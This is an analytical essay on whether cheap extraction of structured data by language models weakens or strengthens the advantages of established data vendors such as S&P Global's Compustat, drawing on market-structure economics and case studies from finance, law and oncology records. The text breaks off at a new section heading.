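# Does Cheap Data Extraction by Language Models Erode or Entrench Proprietary Data Advantages?

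## What language models extract, and what a data advantage is made of

Many professions depend on databases built from documents. Lawyers search judgments by court and point of law, and investors compare companies using figures from annual reports. A structured dataset made for one industry or profession is called a vertical dataset. A few firms, including S&P Global, Bloomberg, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, have sold access to such datasets for decades. Rivals found them hard to copy, partly because people had to read the documents and type in the contents. Large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and follow written instructions, now do much of this work for from cents to a few dollars a document. Economists, investors and the firms themselves disagree about whether this weakens or strengthens the owners of established datasets.

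Extraction here means turning documents written for people into structured records made up of named fields with values. Security researchers also use the word for distillation, or training one model on another's outputs to copy its behaviour, but that is a separate subject.

### From an annual report to a row in a database

Compustat, a database that S&P Global sells to investors and universities, records revenue, debt, profit and hundreds of other items for each company and year. Its figures can differ from those in the 10-K, the annual report that companies listed in the United States file with the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In its 10-K for 2007, the parcel company UPS reported a steep fall in operating profit, almost all of it due to a $6.1 billion pension charge. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) explains that Compustat treats the charge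 as a one-off and moves it to a column for special items, so that the profit figure better reflects the underlying business.

Obtaining the filing is easy because the SEC publishes every 10-K online for free. Other documents are harder to get. For *Structured Data Extraction from Real Estate Documents*, Shehbaz and Moreno-García (2026) needed the questionnaires that home sellers around Aberdeen fill in about heating, asbestos, legal disputes and other matters. The local property website had no official interface for programs, so they found its undocumented addresses by watching the traffic between a browser and the site, then downloaded 3,965 files through a logged-in session. A language model can help write a program to do this, but using one does not give anyone permission to use the files, and if the owner blocks access to them, none of the later steps can start.

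Layout is the next difficulty. A person can see that a number belongs to the column headed 2007, but a program has only characters at positions on a page or, with a scan, only an image. Older software relied on rules for each form, or on models trained on page layout, such as LayoutLM, which need labelled examples of each new kind of document. General models now convert whole reports into text with the tables largely intact. In *LEDGER*, Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues (2026) converted 4,999 annual reports with a median length of 124 pages, and found the digits almost always right but the alignment of complicated tables less dependable. A slipped column can put a correct number in the wrong year. In Aberdeen, layout kept whole documents out of the extraction. Shehbaz and Moreno-García sent the model only the 2,781 files with plain, selectable text and set aside the scans and the forms with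 tick boxes, about 30 per cent of the collection.

People first extracted these fields by hand, and some still do. Compustat's analysts read the financial statements, the management's commentary and the footnotes. Rule-based extraction came later. In 2009 the SEC began to require companies to tag the figures in their statements in a machine-readable format called XBRL, and a simple program can collect the tagged values. However, companies tag inconsistently and add tags of their own. Where no tags existed, firms trained a separate model for each task. Nicolas Bustamante, founder of the French legal database Doctrine, described that period in an essay that gu-log's *The Vertical SaaS Reckoning* (2026) retells with comments. Every court formatted its rulings differently, so Doctrine's engineers wrote a parser for each court. They also built one set of models to find judges' names and another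 to sort rulings by area of law, and spent years maintaining it all. Bustamante's second company, Fintool, analyses company filings with language models and built no such parsers or specialised models.

A general model needs only an instruction and a schema, which is a list of the wanted fields and the form each value should take. The Aberdeen instruction listed 35 fields and required "null" wherever a form gave no answer. Sellers had described the same heating system as "gas central heating", "GCH" or "mains gas", and a rule for one phrase would have missed the others. Some databases now offer extraction as an ordinary operation. *Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing* (Shankar, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) gives the example of a legal analyst who types "Does this opinion overturn a lower court decision?" and gets an answer for each Supreme Court opinion in the collection.

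The newcomer's table can even contain more than the established one. Liu, Cheng and Lai (2026), in *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures*, went back to the 10-K filings for the figures that companies report by line of business. Compustat's segment file has no record for the pipeline company Kinder Morgan in 2017, although the company's filing reports segments. For Adobe in 2024, structured databases typically keep the three main segments but omit the breakdown of the largest digital products beneath them. These are two selected cases, so they do not show how common the gaps are. Some blanks are correct, since a company with a single segment has no breakdown to report.

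Extracted figures must then be matched to the right company. Deciding which records refer to the same person, company or case is called entity resolution. Compustat does this by giving each company a number, the GVKEY, which rarely changes and stays in the database after a bankruptcy or merger. Models do ordinary matching well. Steiner and Bizer (2026), in *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, used GPT-5.2 to set up a pipeline that merged three lists of large companies, from pairing the columns to choosing which source to trust when values conflicted. Across this and two similar tasks, the merged datasets were about as large and as complete as those from pipelines that graduate students had configured by hand.

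Ownership links are harder to find because the evidence may be in neither record. HEICO owns Blue Aerospace, for example, but their names don't show it. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, Gupta (2026) tested five matching methods on pairs from US procurement records in which parent and subsidiary share no distinctive word. The methods compared names by spelling or meaning and could not look anything up, and none found more than 4.7 per cent of the links. But when Gupta checked such links against the lists of subsidiaries that companies file with their 10-Ks, 64.2 per cent appeared there. Much of the problem is therefore also extraction, but from a second document that somebody has to think to consult.

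The rules for checking and using extracted answers determine what the dataset means. Gun (2026), in *From Prompt to Variable*, ran four model configurations over 10-K filings to record which companies reported economic shocks, stored the answers, and then changed only the rules for using them. For the chipmaker Skyworks, four of 32 quotations about risk factors did not match the source text, so an all-or-nothing rule discarded the entire response, including the answers about shocks that had passed. Rules about what to count mattered more. With one model, 33.7 per cent of filings showed a past or current shock when Gun counted only named events in the section on risks, and 89.4 per cent did when the count included two further sections and a catch-all label. The affected companies looked less likely than others to be in trouble with their lenders under the narrowest rules, but more likely under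 the broadest. The decision to move UPS's pension charge is a rule of the same type. An entrant can write its own rules into a prompt in an afternoon, but customers who have worked with Compustat's rules for years may want only those.

The record also has to be kept current, and companies sometimes revise past figures. After IBM spun off its Kyndryl business in 2021, it restated its 2019 and 2020 figures. Compustat keeps the original annual figures in one series and restated ones in another. S&P also sells a point-in-time version called Snapshot, which keeps every value with the dates on which it stood in the database, so users can see what was known on a given date. Someone testing a trading rule on 2020 needs the numbers that traders had in 2020. Upkeep costs money in other fields too. Hook (2026), in *Market Dynamics, Governance and Open Research Metadata in the AI Era*, lists the ways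 a database of research papers goes stale, as researchers change institutions, journals change publishers and organisations merge. Hook works for Digital Science, which sells such a database, so the firm has an interest in the point, but the examples are easy to verify.

Finally, S&P licenses the rows of data in Compustat. The *Compustat* page in Aalto University's data catalogue for researchers describes a subscription in which GVKEY is one of four company identifiers. A research group with years of files keyed to GVKEY would have to convert them before switching to a cheaper supplier.

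Of the seven steps, a general model takes over most of the reading and field extraction and much of the matching. Someone still has to set the criteria for the checks, and access and licensing still depend on agreements between firms.

### Five things that "proprietary data" can mean

A data advantage is a lasting edge over rivals that comes from data they cannot cheaply obtain. Investors call it a "data moat". The phrase "proprietary data" covers too much to explain where the edge lies. *Defensible Moats for Vertical AI Application Companies in a New Competitive Landscape* (2026), a paper on Stanford Law School's website, credits Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and Wolters Kluwer with "proprietary access" to statutes and case law. But courts write the judgments, and in many places anyone may read them. A large part of what the publishers own is the summaries, classifications and citation links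 that their editors added. Five things tend to go under the one name:

- Exclusive source documents, the original material from which a firm makes its records. Bloomberg collects live prices from trading desks, and a rival cannot copy them from any public source.
- Structure added to public documents. The UPS filing is free; the row that makes UPS comparable with thousands of other companies is S&P's.
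- A long history. Compustat's annual figures go back to 1950.
- Usage data, meaning records of what customers ask, accept, correct and reject. FactSet (2026), which sells financial data and software, reported 241,352 users at the end of February 2026, and their searches can leave a trail that no competitor sees.
- Contractual or legal rights. Publishers' licences restrict the copying of full research articles in bulk, and Hook points out that these terms would still bind if extraction cost almost nothing.

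Most products mix several of these. Compustat combines structure, history and licence terms, so a technology that makes one of them cheap to reproduce may change the price of the whole product less than one would first expect.

### Barriers, complements and learning

Three ideas from economics help to sort the five. A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that a newcomer (the entrant) must face and an established firm (the incumbent) no longer does. Some economists exclude costs that the incumbent also once paid, and S&P did pay analysts to read filings for decades. The difference still matters in practice because S&P has already spent the money, while an entrant without language models would have to spend it before selling a first subscription. Cheap extraction reduces that upfront cost, but it also makes S&P's own updates cheaper, so lower costs alone don't determine who gains.

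A complement is an input that becomes more valuable when another input used with it becomes cheaper, as cheap printers raise the demand for ink. Exclusive source documents are a complement to extraction. Bustamante's example, as retold by gu-log, is a private dataset that about four firms used to buy and that 300 AI start-ups now want. Structure added to public documents is instead a substitute for cheap extraction, because a customer who can pull the figures out of the filings has less reason to pay for them.

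Data-enabled learning is the improvement of a product through data from its own customers. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, model two forms. In one, the firm pools what it learns from all its customers. For example, if lawyers keep skipping the first search result and opening the third, the service can move the third one up for everyone. In the other, the product learns from one customer's repeated use, such as a law firm's preferred wording, and improves only for that customer. Business writers often call both "data network effects", but learning from a single customer is not a network effect, which makes a product more valuable to each user because others use it. Traders join Bloomberg's messaging service, for instance, because the people they trade with are already there. Even where learning does produce a network effect,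 Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, judge it usually weaker than an ordinary network effect and less likely to lock customers in.

The question is which of the five kinds of proprietary data lose value when extraction becomes cheap, which gain value, and for whom: the incumbent, the entrant, the customer who can now do the work in-house, or the company that supplies the model. Chartis' *Stay focused, build moats* recounts that shares in S&P Global, FactSet and others fell in February 2026 as investors hurriedly concluded that customers would build more for themselves.

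There are three main positions. The first is that cheap extraction erodes the advantage, because entrants can now rebuild from public documents what incumbents spent decades assembling. The second is that it entrenches incumbents, because everyone can now process documents but few have documents that others lack. The investment firm Insight Partners takes this view, calling hard-to-access datasets more of a moat in the age of AI than before. The third is that the advantage moves. Hook expects basic structuring to become cheap and commercial value to shift to more difficult refinement. Bustamante takes the first position on public filings and judgments, and the second on data that nobody else can get.

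## The case that cheap extraction erodes the advantage

The argument that cheap extraction erodes data advantages begins with the claim that much of what data vendors sell is public material they have made searchable. The cost of structuring that material kept rivals out. Now that general models do that work, many firms can enter the market, and prices fall.

### Bustamante's essay

Bustamante published his essay on X in February 2026, as software shares were falling. Fortune's *Trillion dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (2026) reports that companies in one software fund lost almost $1 trillion in market value in seven days. Bustamante thought investors were right about the direction but wrong about the timing. According to Ray Data Co's summary of the essay, *10 Years Building Vertical Software* (2026), he reasoned that multi-year contracts protect most revenue for about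 24 months, but investors stop paying extra for profits they no longer expect to last.

Bustamante examines ten things that protect specialised software firms and judges that language models destroy or weaken five of them: interfaces that users spent years learning, industry rules written into code, access to public data, the scarcity of engineers who understand the industry, and the bundling of many products. On public data, he argues that a model which can already read a 10-K makes the vendor's parsing and search layer a commodity. Ray Data Co summarises the change as a fall from hundreds of engineers working for years to ten engineers working for a few months. Bustamante therefore expects far more than one extra competitor in each market. *LLM competition fragments markets from 3 incumbents to 300*, by ayushjj, quotes the line "You go from 3 to 300" on this point.

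Bustamante had a commercial interest in the answer. Fintool sold AI research tools to professional investors in competition with FactSet and Bloomberg, so his essay on how those firms were losing their protection also advertised Fintool. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, had invested in Fintool in 2025. Microsoft bought Fintool about two months after the essay (Chowdhry 2026, *Acquisition Of Fintool Expands AI Capabilities For Financial Research And Microsoft 365*), on terms it did not disclose (Neowin, *Microsoft acquires Fintool to supercharge Excel with financial AI agents*). But Bustamante also admits, against this interest, that Fintool owns no proprietary data and has no network effects, which makes Fintool itself easy to copy.

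### Public material and the cost of structuring it

Much of what vendors sell is reworked public material, but Bustamante treats S&P's credit ratings and Dun & Bradstreet's credit files as private data that models cannot replace. The ratings are opinions formed under a regulated method and backed by decades of default records, and the files cover more than 500 million businesses. He considers data exposed, public or not, if someone else can obtain, license or synthesise it. A terminal built on prices licensed from stock exchanges is therefore at high risk, even though the prices are not free.

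Doctrine's history is partial evidence against the idea that structuring costs kept rivals out. The company competed with LexisNexis and Westlaw while it still relied on hand-built parsers, and according to gu-log's retelling it became Europe's largest legal information platform. The cost did slow it down, because almost no engineers understood legal reasoning. Lawyers gave the engineers weekly lectures, and new recruits took months to become productive.

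At Fintool, investment professionals write their methods into plain text files that a model follows. The file for valuing a company from its expected cash flows took a week to write. When the essay was debated on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one commenter doubted that anyone could write down an industry's rules so quickly. The commenter also expected checking to become harder as model output replaced fixed code. Gun's work on company filings supports the doubt, because small changes in the rules for using extracted answers reversed a finding. But the same commenter fully agreed that access to public data is no longer a real advantage, if it ever was one.

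Others in the debate reported opposite experiences. One, who had worked on reading invoices by computer on and off for about 30 years, said the problem had disappeared within a year and a model now did the job more accurately than people. Another had asked Gemini Pro for figures from Wikipedia on a list of countries and received working links with wrong numbers. The first model was given the document, as in an extraction pipeline, while the second also had to find the facts. Two anecdotes are not enough to judge how accurate extraction is, but the invoice case is closer to what a data vendor does.

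Vendors of specialised AI software reply that reading is the easy part. a16z's *In Defense of Vertical Software*, which argues for companies like the AI vendor Hebbia, says the entire problem is the "last mile" between a capable model and a product that professionals can use. Hebbia has an interest in that conclusion too. If the conclusion is right, companies that have already covered the last mile are still protected, because an entrant has to pay for that work as well as for extraction.

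### How many firms a market can support

The argument that cheap extraction leads to many firms depends on the economics of fixed and sunk costs. A fixed cost stays the same however many customers a firm has. A sunk cost is one a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Paying analysts to read 20 years of filings is both, because the work costs the same for one subscriber as for a thousand, and the firm cannot recover the wages if nobody subscribes.

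The economist John Sutton worked out what such costs do to markets in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, a book first published in 1991. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, give its simplest formula. Suppose customers spend a fixed total S on a kind of data over the life of the product, and N identical firms compete by choosing how much to supply. Each firm earns revenue of S/N. With this type of competition, known as Cournot competition, a share 1/N of the price is profit, so each firm makes S/N² before paying its cost of entry, σ. Firms keep entering until S/N² has fallen to σ. The number of firms is then:

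N* = √(S/σ)

The price is c/(1 − 1/N), where c is the cost of serving one more customer and N is the number of firms. The price is 50 per cent above that cost with three firms and 11 per cent above it with ten.

The number of firms grows only with the square root of the fall in entry costs, so going from three firms to 300 requires entry costs to fall 10,000-fold. Ray Data Co's summary is vague about staffing, but if it means that ten engineers can do in six months what took 200 engineers three years, the labour needed falls 120-fold. The formula then gives about 33 firms.

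Other models of competition give different answers. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (Polo, 2016) reviews several, including the logit model, in which each product keeps its own appeal to some customers, and Salop's circle, in which customers choose between neighbouring products and switch readily for a better price. The table applies the same 120-fold fall to a market that starts with three firms.

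| How firms compete | Firms after the fall | Drop in margin over cost | Fall in entry cost needed for 300 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products keep their own appeal (logit) | about 240 | about 33% | about 150-fold |
| Firms choose how much to supply (Cournot) | about 33 | about 94% | 10,000-fold |
| Close neighbours compete on price (Salop) | about 15 | about 96% | 1,000,000-fold |

Bustamante's figure of 300 is therefore plausible only where the newcomers differ enough to avoid much price competition. Where they sell nearly the same data from the same filings, price competition leaves room for a few dozen firms at most, but that many is enough to remove nearly all of the margin. Incumbents selling structured public data would suffer in either case, and the fall in price matters more to customers than the number of firms.

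These results assume that the whole cost of entry falls. But an entrant also has to win customers who describe themselves as "a FactSet shop", and in France Doctrine spent years earning accreditation for access to government data. If structuring made up half of the cost of entry and other costs stayed the same, free extraction would halve σ, and the Cournot formula would give four firms instead of three, the small change Bustamante dismisses. If structuring made up nine-tenths, the formula would give nine firms. The erosion argument depends heavily on this share, and Bustamante's staffing comparison covers only engineers.

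Small changes in entry cost can still matter to an incumbent with few rivals. *Entry Exit and the Determinants of Market Structure*, a study of service industries, estimated that a 7 per cent cut in the average sunk cost of entry would reduce a monopolist's long-run profits as much as having one competitor would. The estimate comes from other industries, so it is only a rough guide to what a data vendor would lose.

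The threat of entry might even hold prices down before anyone enters. Polo writes that for it to do so fully, the entrant must have the same costs as the incumbent, win customers immediately by charging less, and recover its investment when it leaves. Language models make the last condition easier to meet, because an entrant can pay for extraction by the document instead of hiring a department. But customers do not switch immediately. Bloomberg's contracts run for at least two years and companies take 12 to 18 months to approve a purchase, which gives an incumbent time to match a lower price.

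Firms that enter a market also may not find customers. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) models firms competing for limited customer attention. The number of firms is B* = pA/k − z, where A is total attention, p is what a firm earns from each unit of it, k is the cost of entry, and z is the pull of staying with the current supplier or buying nothing. When k falls, more firms enter, but each gets less attention and average profit stays at zero. If some products are better than others and popular ones attract further users, a few get most of the attention. Catovic's evidence is from mobile apps. The top 1 per cent of publishers that earn money on the US App Store take about 94 per cent of its revenue, and close to a quarter of all apps have fewer than 100 downloads. Professional databases depend less on being noticed than apps do, since law firms and banks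 compare suppliers before they buy. Even so, three database suppliers could keep most of the customers after 300 start-ups had entered.

### When rivals spend on quality instead

Sutton's best-known result concerns markets in which firms choose how much to spend, without being able to recover it, on things like advertising and research. Polo adds buying content that others cannot reproduce. If customers respond strongly to such spending, lower entry costs do not bring in more firms, because existing firms spend more on quality and a newcomer has to match them.

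Polo illustrates this with a simple model in which each firm's share of customers depends on its spending on quality relative to its rivals', and γ measures how strongly customers respond to that spending. When γ is 1 or less, the number of firms grows without limit as entry costs become small compared with the market. When γ is above 1, the number of firms cannot exceed γ/(γ − 1), even if entry is almost free. The limit is 11 firms at γ = 1.1 and three at γ = 1.5. In that three-firm market, each firm spends nearly all of its gross profit on quality.

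Data vendors can afford this kind of spending. About five years before the essay, Doctrine began building its own library of legal commentary and annotations, after the team decided that public case law was not enough. S&P paid $44 billion for the data company IHS Markit, which Bustamante describes as a way to protect the business by bundling data products. If extraction becomes cheap for everyone, incumbents can spend the money that once went to parsers on original content and acquisitions like these.

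Nobody has measured γ for customers of vertical datasets, so how strongly they respond to extra quality is uncertain. An analyst who needs last year's revenue for 40 companies gains little from a better product once the figures are right, so many cheap suppliers could serve that need. But a fund testing a trading strategy can lose money because of one missing bankruptcy, so it would pay for the most complete history. The same vendor often serves both kinds of customer, so cheap extraction could split its market between many suppliers of current figures and a few suppliers of the most complete records.

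Customers would not necessarily be worse off with fewer firms. Ford and Stern found that in Sutton's model quality rises faster than price as firms spend more, so customers get more for their money even as the market becomes more concentrated. A policymaker who only counted data vendors would miss that gain.

### Customers who extract for themselves

The advantage can erode without new entrants if customers stop buying. The commenter who works with invoices replaced the purchase with a general model instead of switching to a cheaper supplier, and concluded that whole companies selling invoice-reading software were now obsolete. Similarly, the legal analyst in Shankar and colleagues' example, who queries judgments directly, could do without part of a legal database.

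A fund that extracts its own data also has less to build than a new vendor, because it needs only the companies it follows and the fields it uses, not every company a subscriber might look up. FactSet charges $15,000 or more per user each year, so a team of ten pays at least $150,000. Reading 2,000 filings at $2 each would cost $4,000. Most of the in-house cost would therefore be paying people to check the output, fix what breaks and keep identifiers consistent, and one specialist's salary could use up much of the saving. A large fund that already employs data engineers has more to gain than a small one.

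The calculation is different for whole products. TBPN Digest's *Public software companies trade at 4x revenue* (2026) reports investor Logan Bartlett's estimate that a company of 1,000 people would pay about $250,000 a year for Slack, the workplace messaging service, and about $2 million a year to run its own equivalent. That eightfold gap can't be applied to a table of financial figures, but an in-house replacement for a data product could also have costs that appear only after the first version works.

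A former FactSet employee made a related objection on Hacker News, arguing that customers pay vendors to take on the cost and risk of maintenance under a contract, much as they would buy insurance. A bank that extracts its own figures has nobody else to blame when one is wrong. That gives customers a reason to keep paying, but once a bank can credibly do the work itself, its own cost limits what the vendor can charge. The vendor may then have to lower its prices even if it loses no subscribers.

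Such a ceiling exists only where the customer can get the source documents. Bustamante expects truly private data to become more valuable. According to Ray Data Co, he expects the largest gains to go to some mid-sized firms that own such data and adopt AI early, ahead of both complacent incumbents and start-ups with no data of their own.

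## The case that cheap extraction strengthens incumbents

Some investors and economists center their argument on truly private data, which Bustamante treats as an exception to his. They reason that established firms have had decades to collect documents that others cannot get.

### Why documents gain value when reading them gets cheap

*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, explains that when an input becomes cheaper, demand rises for its complements and falls for its substitutes. As arithmetic became cheaper, for example, people wanted more of the hardware and software in digital cameras and less of the chemicals used for film. The article applies this principle to prediction, by which the three economists mean using known information to fill in what is missing. Their later book, *Prediction Machines*, counts data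 among the complements of prediction, according to Bylin's reading notes, *Book: Prediction Machines* (2022). Extraction is prediction in this sense, since a model reading a 10-K predicts what a careful analyst would have entered in each field. On this reasoning, cheaper extraction makes the documents more valuable and reduces the value of the analysts' labour.

The formal result is narrower and does not cover source documents. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2019), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb show that prediction complements judgment, the work of deciding what each possible outcome is worth, as long as judgment is not too difficult. Whether a particular archive gains value depends on what customers would pay for its contents, as an example with invented numbers shows.

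Suppose an incumbent and an entrant have the same extraction tool. Both can get 200,000 public documents, and the incumbent also has 500,000 private ones. Over the life of the product, customers will pay a total of $30 for the record from each public document and $6 for the record from each private one. Extraction by hand costs $20 a document, so the incumbent makes $10 on each public document and does not process the private ones. The entrant stays out because two firms that each spend $20 cannot both recover their costs from $30.

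Then a model cuts the cost to $1. The entrant joins the market and sells the same public records as the incumbent, so price competition removes nearly all the profit on them. But the incumbent now earns $5 on each private document.

| Profit | By hand, $20 a document | By model, $1 a document |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, public documents | $2 million | about zero |
| Incumbent, private documents | zero | $2.5 million |
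| Entrant | zero | about zero |

The incumbent ends up $500,000 better off, while the entrant earns almost nothing from the same tool. The incumbent would lose overall if it had fewer than 400,000 private documents, or if customers would pay less than $5 per private record. Most of the gain comes when the extraction cost first drops well below what customers will pay. A further cut from $1 to 10 cents would add only 18 per cent to the archive's value. Hedge Fund Alpha, an investment publication, compares such archives to shale oil deposits in the 1960s, which were obviously valuable but too expensive to develop.

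Flatiron Health turns cancer patients' records into research datasets. Its head of oncology research, Aaron Cohen, said in *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models* (Borfitz, 2025) that trained staff could extract complicated details well, but only for a limited number of patients and types of cancer. By April 2026, the company had used a model to extract a dataset covering 374,000 US patients with prostate cancer, according to *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research* by its clinical director (Hankinson, 2026).

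The firm that sells a dataset may not own the documents behind it. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, expects value to move to holders of private records, such as a healthcare system with 30 years of patient records or a law firm with its own case outcomes, neither of which is a data vendor. If a vendor depends on a hospital's documents, the hospital can ask for a higher fee once extraction is cheap. In the example above, it could charge almost $5 a document and take nearly the whole gain. Complementarity therefore favours whoever controls the documents, which includes vendors only if they own the documents or have a secure exclusive right to use them.

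Management research gives a related reason to expect established firms to gain. In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) apply David Teece's argument that when rivals can easily copy an invention, the profit tends to go to firms that own the other things needed to sell it. EMI developed the CT scanner, for example, but General Electric and Siemens had the factories, hospital sales teams and service networks to build a business on it. Hydari and Muzaffar count structured extraction among the AI abilities that are easy to copy. However, they consider private data a weaker asset than professional sign-off or an audit trail, because an AI product could in principle work with different data.

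### Records that people have already checked

Incumbents also own records that their staff extracted and checked by hand. These records are useful even after the staff stop reading documents, because they help measure how often the model is wrong. The usual method is to run the model on documents with known answers, count the errors, change the instructions and run it again.

Flatiron tested its prostate cancer extraction on 349 to 500 patients whose records two people had read. On three important items, such as the date of first diagnosis, the model's F1 score, which combines missed and wrong answers, was 0.5 to 2.1 points below that of expert readers. Cohen told Borfitz that the test needs its own set of answers because evaluators who assume a single human reader is right cannot see the cases where the model was right and the reader wrong. In an earlier study of 14 types of cancer, the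 model sometimes confused the tests for a first diagnosis of advanced disease with signs that the disease was getting worse. The team then improved the guidance for both the model and the human readers.

Records made by human readers can also show that a model is following a different rule from theirs. In *Evaluation of large language model (LLM)-based clinical abstraction of electronic health records*, a study from the cancer-testing company Tempus, the model filled in 38.5 per cent of the biomarker items that two human readers had left blank, mainly because it often included results from Tempus's own tests, while the readers recorded only results from other laboratories. A newcomer without the readers' records might have counted these entries as extra information.

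Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect companies' finished work, such as final reports and signed contracts, to lose value as general models learn to approximate it. They expect records of corrections, rejections and near misses to keep their value, because these show where mistakes happen and rarely appear in public. In Compustat, the adjusted profit figure for UPS is finished work, and any notes on why analysts moved the pension charge would keep their value longer. Catalini and colleagues conclude that incumbents in regulated fields have an advantage, provided they turn decades of experience with such mistakes into usable records. Their paper is theoretical and does not measure the effect for data vendors.

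A test set is a fairly small asset, however. A rival with access to the same patient notes could pay two people to each read 500 patients' records. At two hours per record, that would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. Flatiron has also published its checking method. Large collections of checked records used to matter more because developers needed them for training. In December 2023 Flatiron Health still found, in *Scaling real-world data curation through machine learning and large language models*, that training a language model on hand-labelled examples could work better than giving it detailed instructions. By 2025 Cohen's team was getting results close to those of its human readers with instructions based on ten years of experience. The guidelines for a single form can contain hundreds of rules, which would take a rival much longer to reproduce than the test set.

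### Who can pay for mistakes

In finance and medicine, a wrong record can lead to a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry. Catalini and colleagues argue that this risk favours firms with money. A firm must pay for staff and tools to check records before it earns any revenue, and if it guarantees its answers, it needs reserves to pay for errors. A firm that checks more has fewer losses, so it pays less for insurance and capital and can expand faster than a rival with the same model. Regulators strengthen the effect when they require audits, because customers who have approved one supplier do not want to repeat the process with another.

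Entrants can get around part of this. Catalini and colleagues mention ElevenLabs, a young voice AI company that launched an insured AI agent in February 2026 after outside testers certified it. *Defensible Moats for Vertical AI Application Companies in a New Competitive Landscape* describes Jump, a start-up that records financial advisers' client meetings and produces notes that meet record-keeping rules. Jump reached about 27,000 advisers, roughly one in ten in the United States, in under two years. Neither company sells a vertical dataset, but both show that new firms can buy insurance or build compliance into a product without decades of history.

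### Completeness and the "walled garden"

Some customers pay for a complete collection, because a lawyer who misses a few old judgments can lose a case that a full search would have won. Suppose that in the example, customers who account for a quarter of the spending on public records will buy only from the firm that also has the private archive. The incumbent keeps $1.5 million of revenue from them and spends $200,000 on extraction, so it still makes $1.3 million on documents that the entrant also has.

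Evidence from data buyers supports the idea that unusual records are the scarce ones. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), based on fieldwork among companies buying data for AI, reports that developers of medical AI are often short of rare cases and of people to label them, even when they have plenty of data overall. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) makes a similar point about synthetic data. Any firm can generate it, but one with a large real dataset has more unusual cases to build on, so a tool open to everyone can still favour the incumbent. Newcomers do better where the real data are public, as with the protein structures behind Google DeepMind's AlphaFold.

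In *Fruits of the Walled Garden* (October 2025), Marc Andrusko and Alex Rampell of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argue that AI companies like OpenAI now compete with the start-ups they supply. They recommend that start-ups respond by finding data nobody else has, rather than by trying to build a better product from the same inputs. They call a source of such data a "walled garden" when the data is valuable, kept up to date, and hard to get because it is private, regulated or available only under licence. Their two examples are the legal database vLex and the medical search service OpenEvidence.

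This advice supports the case for exclusive data more than the case for incumbents. Andrusko and Rampell are writing for start-ups, and several of the datasets they propose, including shipping records and climate data, have no owner yet. They also propose collecting building permits, zoning applications and inspection records from thousands of local governments. Many of those documents are public, so a start-up's advantage would come mostly from the work of assembling them. Cheap extraction makes that work easier for the start-up and for any competitor that follows. The advantage would last longer if the start-up signed exclusive agreements.

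Andreessen Horowitz makes money by investing in start-ups, and the article ends by inviting founders who are building walled gardens to get in touch. Casado and Lauten (2019), partners at the firm, were more sceptical in *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*. They suspected that simply having more data than rivals gave many companies limited protection. The two articles are compatible if exclusive access protects a firm and volume alone does not.

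Insight Partners has a similar interest. In *Building a moat in the age of AI*, Gatto and Sheff (2025) make the firm's case for hard-to-get data on the grounds that companies can now train models on it. Their example is Motorq, a company Insight has invested in, which spent years arranging direct access to vehicle data from carmakers. Motorq's protection comes from its agreements and connections with the carmakers, which a new company can also seek if the carmakers are willing.

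### Where the argument can fail

An archive may contain little that customers want. Lichtenberger notes in *Proprietary Data Is Not What You Think It Is* that some exclusive datasets serve small or declining uses, and that rivals can build around a dataset that adds little. In the example, if customers paid $1.50 per private record, the archive would earn $250,000, one-eighth of the $2 million the incumbent lost on public documents.

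HFS Research reports a related warning from Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, that companies' private data may be less useful than they think. Bloomberg had trained a model on its own financial archive, and a general model then did better on financial tasks, which Mollick saw as part of a pattern. The case is now old, and it concerns data used for training. A better general model can make up for missing training material, but it cannot work out a bond dealer's quote from a particular morning if nobody published it. Private archives are safer where customers need the facts in them than where they only help a model write or reason.

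Owners may also license their documents to everyone. According to *Defensible Moats for Vertical AI Application Companies in a New Competitive Landscape*, the big legal publishers now share data with other companies' AI products. LexisNexis, for instance, supplies case law to Harvey, a legal AI start-up that competes with it for some customers.

An archive's owner may have a good economic reason to license it to start-ups, because they may be its best customers. In *Neither Consent nor Property*, one more record is worth less to a buyer that already has more data. Its value falls in line with e^(−ρx), where x is the amount of data the buyer has and ρ sets how quickly the value falls. If the value halves with every million records, a firm that already has three million would pay only an eighth as much for the next one as a firm that has none. Licensing to start-ups therefore earns the owner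 more, but it also gives entrants the documents that were supposed to keep them out. How much the entrants benefit depends on the licence fee, and an owner that sets it high enough can take most of their profit.

Finally, an incumbent may be slow to use its archive because a new product would compete with its old one. In the example, the incumbent makes $2 million a year from hand-extracted public records. Suppose it can sell its private records only through a cheap AI service that would replace customers' current subscriptions. Until an entrant arrives, launching the service would gain the incumbent $2.5 million but lose it up to $2 million. The net gain could be as little as $500,000, a small reward for the risk and effort. An entrant with the same archive would gain the full $2.5 million.

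Incumbents lose their reason to wait once entry looks certain, because competition will then remove their old profit anyway. Ray Data Co reports that FactSet's market value fell from $20 billion to under $8 billion, which gave the complacent incumbents Bustamante describes a clear warning. Flatiron moved faster than those incumbents. In December 2023 it answered "Probably not" to the question of whether language models would completely change how it prepared data, and less than two and a half years later it had the model-extracted prostate cancer dataset.

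## The case that the advantage moves to other parts of the business

Both cases so far treat a dataset as one asset that gains or loses value. A third group expects cheap extraction to make the basic structure free, while customers keep paying for harder refinement, kinds of data that nobody has structured before, or things that have little to do with data, such as how a product fits into their daily work. Hook's paper gives the most detailed account of the first two possibilities. It covers research metadata, the records of who wrote a paper, where they work, who funded the research and what the paper cites.

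### The ring between free and paid data

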